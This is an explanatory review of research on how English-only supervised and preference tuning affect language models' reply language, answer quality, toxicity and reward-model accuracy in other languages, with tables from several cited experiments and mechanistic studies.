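The English tuning made the model worse at replying to Turkish users in Turkish but much better at following English requests to reply in Turkish. The line rate for such requests rose from 1.1% to 78.3% after SFT and to 85.7% after preference tuning.

The base model did so badly because it had not learned to follow instructions, which English examples can teach. It could already write in the other languages, as 90.7% of its answers passed with one worked example in the prompt and 95.0% passed with five. Multilingual SFT gave no advantage over English SFT (78.2% against 78.3%) because every prompt in this part of the benchmark is in English.

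Preference tuning improved the result by 7.4 points with English data and by 11.2 points with the half-multilingual data. English preference tuning did carry over here, since a model tuned only on English judgements got better at producing Turkish or Hindi on request. But a user who writes in Turkish normally doesn't add "reply in Turkish", so the model has to infer the language, and English data gives it almost no training in that.

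### How few examples SFT needs

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, looked for the smallest amount of non-English SFT data that would fix the problem. They used no preference tuning and worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model.

They began with 3,200 English conversations written by volunteers for the Open Assistant project, then replaced 200 of them with Spanish conversations, making the data 6.25% Spanish. In further versions, they replaced another 200 at a time with conversations in Russian, German, Chinese and French. The total stayed at 3,200, so more data could not explain any improvement.

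GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the models' answers to 300 prompts, translated into each language, for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Any answer in the wrong language automatically got a 1. The 200 Spanish conversations significantly raised scores in most of the other languages, including some that were not in the SFT data. Scores levelled off at about three languages, or two for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and adding the language being tested usually brought no further gain. Because of the automatic 1, much of the improvement probably comes from replying in the right language rather than from better writing.

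Kew and colleagues also tested whether the number of languages mattered more than the number of examples. Scores rose when they divided a fixed total of 400 non-English conversations among more languages. Adding more Spanish conversations instead helped less. Translated conversations worked about as well as conversations people wrote in the language. The researchers favour the plausible explanation that a few languages are enough for the model to learn a general rule of answering in the language of the question.

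The rule doesn't help if the model can't write the language. Llama 2's pre-training data contains very little Hindi, Greek or Icelandic, and answers in those languages passed a language detector but mostly made no sense. Extra languages also made little difference on multiple-choice common-sense questions or on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Neither task requires the model to write in the language.

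These results make it likely that Meta could have prevented many of Llama 2 Chat's English replies with a small change to its SFT data, but they don't show that the effect would have lasted through five rounds of preference tuning on mostly English data.

### English preference tuning after bilingual SFT

The Command R experiment leaves the same gap, because the model with multilingual SFT also received multilingual preference data. *Got Compute, but No Data* (Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo, 2025) tested the missing combination in Finnish. It used Poro 34B, a base model pre-trained on 129 billion tokens of Finnish, far more than Llama 2 was pre-trained on in any language but English.

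The first experiment varied the SFT data. After training on 4,692 English conversations alone, the model answered 47.45% of Finnish prompts in Finnish. Adding about 400 conversations translated into Finnish raised this to 90.00%, and adding all 4,399 raised it to 95.68%. The prompts came from a Finnish translation of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as including certain keywords or using a particular format.

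After applying DPO with 7,221 English preference pairs to the model trained on all the SFT data, the share of replies in Finnish fell from 95.68% to 94.70%, a difference of five answers out of 510. The share of Finnish instructions that the model followed correctly rose from 34.48% to 36.65%, and the English score rose from 39.97% to 43.55%.

The Finnish gain is about 17 more instructions out of nearly 800, so it could be noise. Scores varied by more than that among the SFT models, where the one with 20% of the Finnish data scored four points lower than the one with 10%. However, Zosa and colleagues also trained one version on Finnish pairs and another on pairs in both languages, and both beat the SFT model in Finnish and in English. That makes a real but small gain more likely. At the least, English preference tuning did no visible harm to a model that already knew to answer in Finnish.

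The researchers suggest that DPO didn't improve the reply language because both answers in each pair were in the same language. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) instead chose pairs that penalise the wrong language and trained with ORPO, which combines SFT and preference tuning in one step. Language confusion fell, with no significant loss on a multiple-choice test of Korean knowledge.

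*TLPO* (2026) compared ways of reducing language confusion and found that SFT made it worse. On a strict test that failed any answer containing English, the original models passed 63.27% of the time. SFT lowered this to 47.20%, while the preference-tuning methods DPO and ORPO raised it to 72.73% and 69.75%. So preference tuning can help models reply in the right language when developers train for it directly.

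## How far do gains from English preference data reach into other languages?

English preference tuning can improve a model's answers in languages it already handles well, but adding a few other languages to the data can help much more. In an experiment with 23 languages, tuning on English prompts alone raised the net win-rate in the other 22 by 7.3 points with the better of two methods. Dividing the same number of prompts among five languages raised it by 19.4 points in the 18 languages not used. There is less evidence for low-resource languages such as Swahili and Bengali, and it is less encouraging.

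### An experiment with 23 languages

Dang and colleagues started from Aya 23 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Cohere's research arm. It had gone through pre-training and SFT in 23 languages, including Hindi, Korean, Persian and Ukrainian, but no preference tuning. The researchers could therefore compare the same model immediately before and after preference tuning, which isn't possible with the Llama 2 models Meta released.

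They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT and ran them through a translation model to get versions in the other 22 languages. Two Cohere models, Command and Command R+, answered each prompt, and a reward model ranked the two answers. The researchers then built four training mixtures:

| Mixture | Languages | Prompts per language | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | English | 50,000 | 50,000 |
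| Five languages | English, German, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 23 languages, small | All 23 | About 2,200 | 50,000 |
| 23 languages, large | All 23 | 10,000 | 230,000 |

Three of the mixtures have the same total, so differences between them can't come from the amount of data.

The researchers trained one model with DPO and one with RLOO on each mixture. DPO training used the ranked pairs, while RLOO training used only the prompts. During RLOO training, the model wrote two new answers to each prompt, and the reward model that had ranked the pairs scored those answers.

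GPT-4-Turbo then compared each tuned model's answers with those of the original Aya 23 on 200 translated prompts per language. Under its instructions, a good answer was in the right language, did what the prompt asked, made sense and was fluent. The table shows the net win-rates in percentage points.

| Method | Mixture | English | Average of all 23 languages | Average of languages left out of training |
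|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | English only | +18.5 | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| DPO | Five languages | +22.0 | +4.7 | +3.8 |
| DPO | 23 languages, small | +8.0 | +9.9 | |
| DPO | 23 languages, large | +26.5 | +11.2 | |
| RLOO | English only | +9.0 | +7.5 | +7.3 |
| RLOO | Five languages | +25.0 | +18.6 | +19.4 |
| RLOO | 23 languages, small | +16.0 | +16.0 | |
| RLOO | 23 languages, large | +18.0 | +16.4 | |

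With English-only data, DPO and RLOO both have positive average gains across the other 22 languages, but DPO's +2.0 could be noise. At 200 prompts per language, the margin of error would be about 2.7 points even if all 4,400 comparisons were independent, which they aren't because the prompts are translations of one another. RLOO's +7.3 is too large to dismiss as noise.

When DPO was trained on English-only preference data, other languages gained about a ninth as much as English. With RLOO, they gained about four fifths as much. These fractions are rough because each English figure is based on only 200 prompts.

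Adding German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese more than doubled RLOO's average gain. The table's averages imply a mean gain of about 13 points in those four languages, less than the 19.4 points in the languages with no preference training. The gap is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign here that a language needs its own prompts to benefit.

Going from five languages to 23 did not improve RLOO further on these prompts, but it did on summaries of news articles. There, RLOO's net win-rate over 15 languages was +22.2 with English-only data, +34.9 with five languages and +45.4 with the small 23-language mixture. DPO's net win-rate did not rise steadily, at +10.9, +7.1 and +12.1. Longer answers may have inflated DPO's scores, because the best DPO model averaged 234 tokens per answer, against 138 for the original Aya 23 and 171 for the best RLOO model.

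### Why the result supports both claims

Dang and colleagues conclude that English preference tuning transfers to other languages and also that multilingual preference data is "necessary". Both conclusions come from the same numbers, compared in different ways. The English-only RLOO model is 7.5 points ahead of the original Aya 23, so English data helped. But it achieved only 40% of the gain that the five-language model got from the same number of prompts.

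It is therefore fair to call multilingual data "necessary" for the largest improvement, but a model can improve in Korean without it. The experiment supports using English data when a developer has nothing else, at least with RLOO. It also supports translating a few thousand prompts into German or Turkish when the developer can.

### What happens to English

Under RLOO, replacing most of the English data with other languages increased the model's gain in English. The gain rose from 9.0 points to 25.0 when the number of English prompts fell from 50,000 to 10,000 and prompts in four other languages made up the difference. In the small 23-language mixture, which had only about 2,200 English prompts, the English gain was 16.0 points.

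DPO's English gain rose slightly with five languages, fell to 8.0 with the small 23-language mixture, and reached 26.5 with the large one. Dang and colleagues suggest that DPO is more prone to interference between languages. A shortage of English pairs explains the drop at least as well, because English gained the most with the large mixture, which covers the same 23 languages but has 10,000 English pairs. Some of these differences may also be due to chance, since the test used only 200 prompts.

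### Why RLOO transferred better than DPO

Dang and colleagues also compared the RLOO and DPO models directly. Averaged over 23 languages, RLOO won with every mixture, by 4.0 to 12.6 points. Its lead was smallest with English-only data, where the DPO model was 9.0 points ahead in English itself. A developer who tests only in English could therefore easily choose the model that is worse on average across languages.

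The researchers suggest that writing new answers during training helps a model generalise beyond its training prompts. But the two methods also differed in other ways. The DPO models learned from answers by Command and Command R+, while the RLOO models learned from their own. The researchers also used a stronger KL penalty for DPO (β = 0.5) than for RLOO (β = 0.01), which could have limited DPO's gains in every language. They tried several values, though, and may have picked the ones that worked best.

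A later experiment suggests that learning from its own answers matters more for a model than writing them during training. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had two multilingual models write 64 answers to each prompt before training, used a reward model to select a good and a poor one, and then applied DPO. The gains shrank when the answers came from other models, and online tuning did no better than this version of DPO. If that holds for Aya 23, DPO might have transferred better with answers that Aya 23 had written itself. But the *CroCo* models were trained on up to seven European languages at once, so the results don't show how far gains from English-only tuning would carry over to other languages.

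### What else differed between the mixtures

The DPO mixtures differed in both language and how the answers were produced. In an English pair, Command and Command R+ both answered in English. In a Turkish pair, Command R+ answered in Turkish, while Command answered in English and a program translated its answer into Turkish. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time.

Most Turkish pairs therefore trained the model to prefer text written directly in Turkish over translationese. Dang and colleagues intended this, and the preference is useful and can't be trained with English pairs. But the rise in DPO's average from 2.7 to 9.9 points combines the effect of more languages with the effect of this particular contrast, so other kinds of Turkish pairs might have helped less.

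RLOO avoids this problem because it never trained on the pairs. Changing its language mixture changed only the prompts, so its rise from 7.5 to 18.6 points is better evidence that the number of languages matters. However, the reward model was itself multilingual, and Cohere has not released it. The "English only" run used only English prompts, but the judgements behind its rewards may have covered more languages.

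The size of the measured gains also depends on the judge. In a separate check, the reward model and GPT-4-Turbo picked the same answer 87.3% of the time, so RLOO was training the model toward preferences much like the judge's. These win-rates involve no human judges, so they don't show whether people share those preferences. In the published version of the paper, Dang and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the RLOO model trained on the large mixture. The model still led Aya 23, by 12.8 points compared with 16.4 under GPT-4-Turbo. They did not report a second judge for the English-only models.

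Gains from English also transfer more easily to the test prompts than to many real ones, because the test prompts began as English instructions and their compilers avoided references to particular cultures or places. Professional annotators corrected the translations in only five languages. *Pak3H* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for Urdu, criticizes such studies for measuring average performance across languages without examining low-resource languages with distinct cultures. A model could improve at explaining photosynthesis in Urdu without improving at giving advice about a Pakistani wedding.

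Averages can also hide losses in individual languages. Dang and colleagues report results by language only for the large 23-language mixture. With RLOO, every language gained, from +7.0 in French to +36.0 in Hindi. With DPO, Spanish was at −10.5 despite 10,000 Spanish prompts, but that is within the margin of error for one language. Some languages may have got worse under English-only DPO, where the average was close to zero, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to tell.

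### How much depends on the starting model

The "left out" languages were missing only from Aya 23's preference tuning. The model had already been pre-trained on all of them and trained to answer questions in them during SFT. Llama 2 had little of this training, and English-heavy SFT can harm performance in other languages before preference tuning begins. The experiment therefore shows what English preference data adds to a model with a good multilingual foundation, but it can't show that Meta's preference tuning helped Llama 2 Chat in Bengali.

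Dang and colleagues' other comparisons suggest how much the starting model matters. Before any preference tuning, Aya 23 beat the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 by 37.2 points across the 23 languages, even though Meta had used both DPO and PPO on Llama 3. Tuning Aya 23 with RLOO on the large mixture extended the lead to 48.4 points, so most of the lead existed before preference tuning. In English, however, the tuned Aya 23 lost to Llama 3 by 21.5 points.

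### Standard tests after multilingual tuning

Better chat answers could come at the expense of knowledge or reasoning. Dang and colleagues looked for such an alignment tax with translated versions of the exam benchmark MMLU in 15 languages, the arithmetic benchmark MGSM in seven, and three tests of common-sense reasoning:

| Test | Aya 23 | After DPO | After RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual MMLU | 48.2 | 48.5 | 48.0 |
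| MGSM | 36.6 | 36.1 | 35.1 |
| Average of three common-sense tests | 67.6 | 67.7 | 67.8 |

The averages barely moved, but some individual scores changed by several points. On MGSM, RLOO lowered the Spanish score from 45.2 to 38.4, and DPO lowered the Japanese score from 12.8 to 8.4 but raised the French one from 38.8 to 41.2. MGSM has only 250 problems per language, so the Japanese drop amounts to 11 problems.

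These scores are for models tuned on multilingual data. The paper reports no standard tests for the English-only models, so it doesn't show whether English preference tuning has an alignment tax in other languages. The *CroCo* experiment has the same limitation. After DPO in seven languages, one of its models' average scores rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the tuning data. SFT on the translated data lowered the same averages by 5.2 to 8.2 points.

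### English-only DPO on Llama 3

*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of English-only tuning. The paper develops a multilingual tuning method, starting from a public model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. The public model's makers had followed the Zephyr recipe, with SFT on UltraChat and then DPO on the English preference data in UltraFeedback. Yang and colleagues also tested the SFT version, so comparing the two models shows the effect of the English DPO step.

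They measured chat ability with translated AlpacaEval prompts, and GPT-4 compared each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win-rate in the first row adjusts for judges' preference for longer answers. The other rows show accuracy on translated multiple-choice tests. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns average the results for Spanish, Russian, German and French.

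| Measure | English, SFT | English, after DPO | Other four languages, SFT | Other four languages, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win-rate | 9.0 | 17.2 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| ARC | 52.8 | 58.2 | 40.1 | 43.6 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.9 | 47.2 | 49.7 |
| MMLU | 60.5 | 62.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 |
| TruthfulQA (one correct answer) | 30.6 | 38.6 | 28.7 | 33.9 |

Every measure rose in each of the four languages. The win-rate rose 6.3 points outside English, about three quarters of the 8.2-point gain in English. This is much better transfer than DPO achieved with Aya 23, possibly because Aya 23 had less to gain. It had already been through SFT in all its languages, whereas UltraChat is almost entirely English. The experiments also used different preference data, prompts and judges, which may have contributed to the difference.

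DPO also nearly doubled the average length of the answers, from 898 to 1,695 characters. Adjusting for length reduced the average win-rate gain in the four languages by about a third, from 9.6 points to 6.3.

These results suggest that English preference tuning is unlikely to automatically reduce ability in other languages, at least in large European ones. Zephyr, trained with the same recipe, did score lower on the reading test TyDiQA, but most of the drop happened during SFT, and that part doesn't show up in a comparison that starts from the SFT model. TyDiQA also requires a written answer, unlike the multiple-choice tests above.

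### Low-resource languages

Yang and colleagues also tested the English-tuned model in Thai, Bengali and Swahili. Its ordinary win-rate was 14.2% in Thai, 4.4% in Bengali and 3.4% in Swahili, against 17.4% in English. They give no scores for the SFT version in these three languages, so English DPO may have helped a little, had no effect or done harm. Two further rounds of training that included pairs in each language raised the win-rate to 29.6% in Thai and 14.1% in Bengali, but only to 6.3% in Swahili, so English DPO had clearly left room for improvement in Thai and Bengali.

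Preference tuning can also make a model worse in such languages. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO on English pairs together with translations of those pairs into one other language. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the results with the SFT versions. In this test, a length-controlled win-rate of 50% means no change:

| Language | Llama 2 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
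|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 57.8 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| Indonesian | 57.9 | 59.2 | 56.0 |
| Korean | 54.3 | 65.0 | 51.5 |
| Swahili | 38.6 | 46.2 | 28.0 |
| Bengali | 34.9 | 34.8 | 24.6 |

All three models improved in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean but got worse in Swahili and Bengali, even though the training data included pairs in both. Without an English-only run, it isn't clear whether leaving out the Bengali pairs would have lessened or worsened the decline.

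Lee and colleagues think preference tuning becomes unstable when a model is too weak in the language. Llama 3 avoided the loss when they used the same data to train the models to rank English and target-language answers together. It rose to 61.8% in Swahili and 53.9% in Bengali, while Llama 2 stayed below 50% in both.

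## Why does tuning in one language change behaviour in another?

English tuning can change a model's Spanish or Hindi because the model uses many of the same internal parts for all its languages. Researchers have traced this in one case, where tuning on English preference pairs made models produce less toxic text in 17 languages. The explanations for harm have weaker support. Experiments suggest that models reply in English when they fail to switch to the user's language in their last layers. The argument that English-only training leaves Swahili unprotected is derived from the training formula, and the idea that models forget little-used languages fits only some of the results.

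### Shared representations

A language model passes text through many layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, and the model converts the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next word. If an English sentence and its French translation produce similar numbers in the middle layers, training that changes the model's response to one should also change its response to the other.

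*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) examined models' middle layers with the logit lens, which applies a model's final conversion step early to see which word a layer's internal values are closest to. As Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced "eau", "lac" and "soleil". It did not show English equivalents first for grammatical words such as "du". In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of the words Gemma 2 27B wrote, but only 41% of those written by Aya-23-35B, a larger version of the multilingual model that Dang and colleagues tuned.

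The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several tools to the same internal states, and the logit lens found the most English. A version that first adjusts each layer's numbers to resemble those of the last layer pointed more to the language of the task, though this adjustment may hide English that is present. A third tool, which compares the numbers with typical patterns for each language, also found less English than the logit lens.

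Schut and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not depend on reading words out of the middle layers. They computed steering vectors, which are added to a model's internal numbers to push it towards a topic. For example, subtracting the numbers for "hate" from those for "love" gives a vector that makes the model more likely to write about love. Vectors computed from English sentences generally steered Dutch, French, German and Mandarin text better than vectors computed from sentences in those languages. So a change derived from English can affect a model's output in other languages, whether or not the model "thinks" in English.

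### How English preference pairs reduced toxicity in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, applied DPO to six models with 24,576 English preference pairs. In each pair, the chosen continuation of the prompt was harmless and the rejected one was toxic. They compared each model before and after this single step, so SFT can't have caused the difference.

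They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. An automatic classifier scored the continuations. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, averaged across languages. It also shows perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text. Higher perplexity usually means less fluent text.

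| Model | Toxic before DPO (%) | Toxic after DPO (%) | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 | 15.8 | 18.3 |

Toxicity fell by more than half in every model. It fell most in the two smallest, probably because the researchers trained all the parameters in those two models and under 2% in the others. The rise in perplexity may overstate the loss of fluency, because a polite continuation of a hateful prompt is unexpected in any language.

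In mGPT, toxicity fell most in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues also tested whether BLOOM 7.1B had lost ability, using three translated multiple-choice tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. The twelve scores changed by between −0.07 and +0.68 points, which is no sign of an alignment tax from English-only DPO, though the preference data was narrow and some scores were close to chance before tuning.

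To find out why the effect carried over, the researchers examined the neurons in mGPT, which has 24 layers with 8,192 neurons each. A neuron responds to a certain pattern in its input and makes certain words more likely when active. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic English comments from the model's internal numbers, then picked the 100 neurons whose effect best matched what the classifier had learned. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Many of the 36 promote related words in several languages. One promotes "destroyed", the French "détruit", and the beginnings of Polish and Italian words for damage.

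Turning down all 36 neurons by hand cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Turning up four of them made the model continue "I want to" with obscene text in Chinese, French and Spanish. These interventions show that the same neurons affect toxicity in many languages. After English DPO, the neurons were less active in all the languages, which suggests that DPO reduced toxicity by suppressing them, though other changes in the model may have contributed.

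Li and colleagues could partly predict how much each language would benefit. For 200 prompts in each language, they checked how often a prompt's internal representation was closest to that of its own English translation. In mGPT, this rate correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, which accounts for about half the variation between languages. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 in BLOOM and Llama 2. But the languages that benefited most are also related to English, and the four that benefited least had the least pre-training text, so the correlation doesn't show which of these factors matters.

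Shared neurons explain how English preference data can help in a language missing from the data, and why it helps less when the model represents that language differently from English. They don't explain why performance in a language would get worse, since weak sharing should leave it roughly unchanged. The result may also be specific to toxicity, because a model can avoid insults in Telugu without writing good Telugu. The researchers also could not test low-resource languages, because the toxicity classifier didn't support them.

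### What the KL penalty does not measure

If English training can change other languages for the better, it can also change them for the worse. The KL penalty is an average over the training prompts, so it may not catch this. With the prompts grouped by language, the quantity that online preference tuning maximises is

J = Σ w(L) × [ R(L) − β × KL(L) ]

where w(L) is the share of training prompts in language L, and R(L) and KL(L) are the average reward and the average KL for that language. If no prompts are in Swahili, w(Swahili) is zero and the Swahili term disappears.

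Suppose β is 0.1 and the average KL is 2 on English prompts and 50 on Swahili prompts. If training uses only English prompts, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, whatever the Swahili KL is. If 1% of the prompts were in Swahili, the penalty would rise to about 0.25, and limiting the Swahili change would reduce it. DPO with only English preference pairs doesn't directly penalise the Swahili change either, because its loss covers only the answers in those pairs.

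This argument from the formula shows only that behaviour in Swahili can change without a penalty. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove something similar for models that write out their reasoning before answering. They show that if training rewards only the final answer, the language of the reasoning can drift without limit. In practice, they found that drift arose on tasks the starting model could not already do, so a change that the objective permits may still be small.

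The toxicity experiment shows that English-only DPO can substantially change a model's responses to prompts in other languages. The change was an improvement in that case, but the KL argument doesn't predict whether such a change will be good or bad.

The KL penalty may also protect other languages indirectly. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on a new task and measured how much performance they lost on unrelated ones. KL on the new task's prompts accounted for 96% of the variation in that loss in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models. Lambert calls this surprising because the measurement used no prompts from the older tasks. If the same held across languages, a small KL in English would usually mean little damage in Swahili. However, the researchers tested the language models on standard English benchmarks. They also trained without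 a KL penalty, so they did not test whether the penalty reduces forgetting.

Other experiments found a looser connection. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between KL and losses on other tasks was 0.52, so KL accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in those losses. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) compared two tuned versions of Qwen3-14B with the same KL of 0.080, and one translated better both into and out of Nepali, Cebuano, English and Chinese. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), which used reward models across languages, found no clear correlation between KL and win-rates. A low KL alone therefore doesn't show that a language is unharmed. A more direct test would measure KL and answer quality on Swahili prompts before and after English-only preference tuning.

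### Why a model may answer in English

On English prompts, a model that always replies in English earns the same reward as one that replies in the user's language. English-only training therefore does not penalise a habit of always replying in English. This argument is also inferred from the training objective, and it doesn't explain where the habit comes from.

Pre-training may be one source of this effect. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied three base models by copying activations from one translation prompt into another, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, activations from a prompt requesting English could switch the output to English from about layer 16. It made no difference whether the two prompts were about the same sentence, so the activations carried the choice of English, not the content. Content became transferable at layer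 17, while the choice of a specific language other than English took effect only around layer 24.

All three models showed this order, and the researchers describe the early signal as an English default. None of the models had been through SFT or preference tuning, so this default was present before either stage. The experiment doesn't show how often a model would choose English unprompted, because the copied numbers came from prompts that asked for English.

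*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* examines the layers of the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3. English words were the leading candidates in the early and middle layers, whether or not the answer ended up in the right language. In the last few layers, words in the user's language overtook them, except when the answer ended up in the wrong language.

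A small intervention at that point had a large effect. The researchers compared the model with a version tuned on multilingual data and found 100 neurons that contributed much more to wrong-language words in the original. Silencing those neurons raised the share of lines in the right language from 36% to 78%, averaged over 14 languages. Accuracy on a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another fell only from 46.4% to 44.9%. In a separate experiment, replacing just the first wrong-language token of an answer with the multilingual version's choice raised the line-level pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%. Much of the problem therefore starts with one wrong-language token, because the rest of the answer continues in that language.

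A failed switch explains how Llama 2 Chat could reply in English although its base model wrote Korean, and why a few hundred SFT examples in other languages help so much. It may also explain why English SFT does more damage than English preference tuning. SFT makes the words of every English answer more likely, whereas preference tuning compares two English answers, so much of the push towards English should cancel out. This last point is an inference, and the mechanism doesn't explain some results, such as why Llama 2 Chat stayed in Spanish much more reliably than in German.

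### Why stray English words appear

A model can also insert an English word into an otherwise Chinese answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* links this to uncertainty about the next word. The researchers measured entropy, which is zero when a model is certain of the next word and rises as probability spreads more evenly over several words. In 15 Chinese answers by Command R, they found nine points where the model switched to English. Average entropy was 1.23 at those points and 0.36 elsewhere. The model was choosing from an average of 3.6 candidate words at the switches and 1.6 elsewhere. At one switch, "called" was the third most likely candidate but still had a 22% chance of selection.

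Nine switches in one language are a small sample, but a larger test supports the explanation. The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Averaged over six languages, 97.2% of Command R's answers had no stray English words at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word. At temperature 1, the average fell to 86.5%, and the figure for Chinese fell from 95.9% to 74.7%.

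The line-level pass rate fell much less, from 98.8% to 96.8% over all 15 languages. Uncertainty about single words therefore explains stray English words well, but is a poor explanation for Llama 2 Chat's English answers to nearly every Korean prompt. It also doesn't establish why preference tuning increased the number of stray words in Command R, because the entropy measurements cover only the finished model and can't show whether preference tuning made it less certain. The researchers also suspect, but did not test, that models learn rare non-English words too poorly in pre-training to give them reliable probabilities, which would let English words in.

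### Do models forget little-used languages?

Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. English tuning might overwrite parameters that a model needs for Swahili, and the tuning data would contain no Swahili examples to restore them.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the training method affects how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. At similar performance on the new task, the SFT versions had lost more performance on unrelated tests. This fits the finding that SFT causes most of the loss in other languages. It might also help explain why RLOO transferred better than DPO in Dang and colleagues' experiment, though that experiment measured gains, not forgetting.

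Forgetting could account for some losses in ability, such as the lower factual scores after instruction tuning. It is a less obvious explanation for the declines in Swahili and Bengali that Lee and colleagues found after DPO. Their training data included preference pairs in those languages, so a lack of training in them can't be the whole reason.

Nor does it explain most English replies. Llama 2 Chat's translations already suggested that tuning had not erased other languages, and the neuron experiment on Llama 3 is stronger evidence. Silencing neurons raised the share of Arabic lines in answers to Arabic prompts from 33% to 85%. Since silencing neurons adds no knowledge, the model must still have been able to write Arabic.

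The results for Korean are less clear. Silencing the neurons raised its share only from 24% to 40%, so the model may have lost some of its Korean, or the researchers may have missed the neurons that mattered. The version with multilingual tuning reached 100%, but that tuning may have brought out Korean the model still had, or taught it again.

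## Can a reward model trained on English judge answers in other languages?

A reward model trained on English can often judge answers in other languages, at least those the underlying model handles well. When researchers tuned a chat model on its own answers in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, a reward model trained on English preference pairs worked at least as well as one trained on translations of those pairs. But English-trained reward models make more mistakes outside English, and there is little evidence on how they perform in low-resource languages.

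### English judgements and English practice

Preference tuning with a reward model uses preference pairs to train the reward model and prompts for the language model to answer. The pairs and prompts can be in different languages. Dang and colleagues' "English only" RLOO run, for example, used English prompts with a multilingual reward model. A developer can also do the reverse and use a reward model trained on English pairs to score Korean answers to Korean prompts. The language model is then trained on its Korean answers, and the English pairs affect only how those answers are scored.

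A reward model trained on English might be able to judge Korean answers, because it usually starts out as a language model that can already read Korean. If it can, a developer could tune a model in Korean without paying for Korean judgements. The developer would still need Korean prompts, but those are much cheaper to translate or collect. This wouldn't show that a model tuned only on English text will improve in Korean.

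### English pairs against translated pairs

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated about 86,000 English preference pairs from five public datasets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version, then tested the models on translations of RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the better answer gets the higher score, so guessing gets 50%.

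The table shows accuracy (%) for reward models built on three starting models. "Same" means the reward model was trained on pairs in the test language.

| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B, same | Llama 3.2 3B, English | Qwen2.5 3B, same | Qwen2.5 3B, English | Qwen2.5 7B, same | Qwen2.5 7B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
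| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 70.7 |

At 3 billion parameters, the English reward models are more accurate in every comparison, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. At 7 billion, the gap shrinks to about a point and reverses in Spanish. The most accurate 7-billion-parameter model in Chinese is trained on Spanish translations, at 73.2%, so English has no special advantage there.

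The averages also don't show how weak the English reward model can be on ordinary Chinese chat. With Llama 3.2, it scored only 54.7% there, barely better than guessing, while the Chinese one scored 68.7%. On Chinese reasoning questions, the English one scored 79.3% and the Chinese one 52.6%. Without the reasoning questions, the Chinese reward models lead in Chinese by 2.8 points with Llama and 1.8 with the smaller Qwen. The reasoning questions include a lot of code, which machine translation can easily damage, so the English reward models' lead may partly reflect bad translations in the other training sets.

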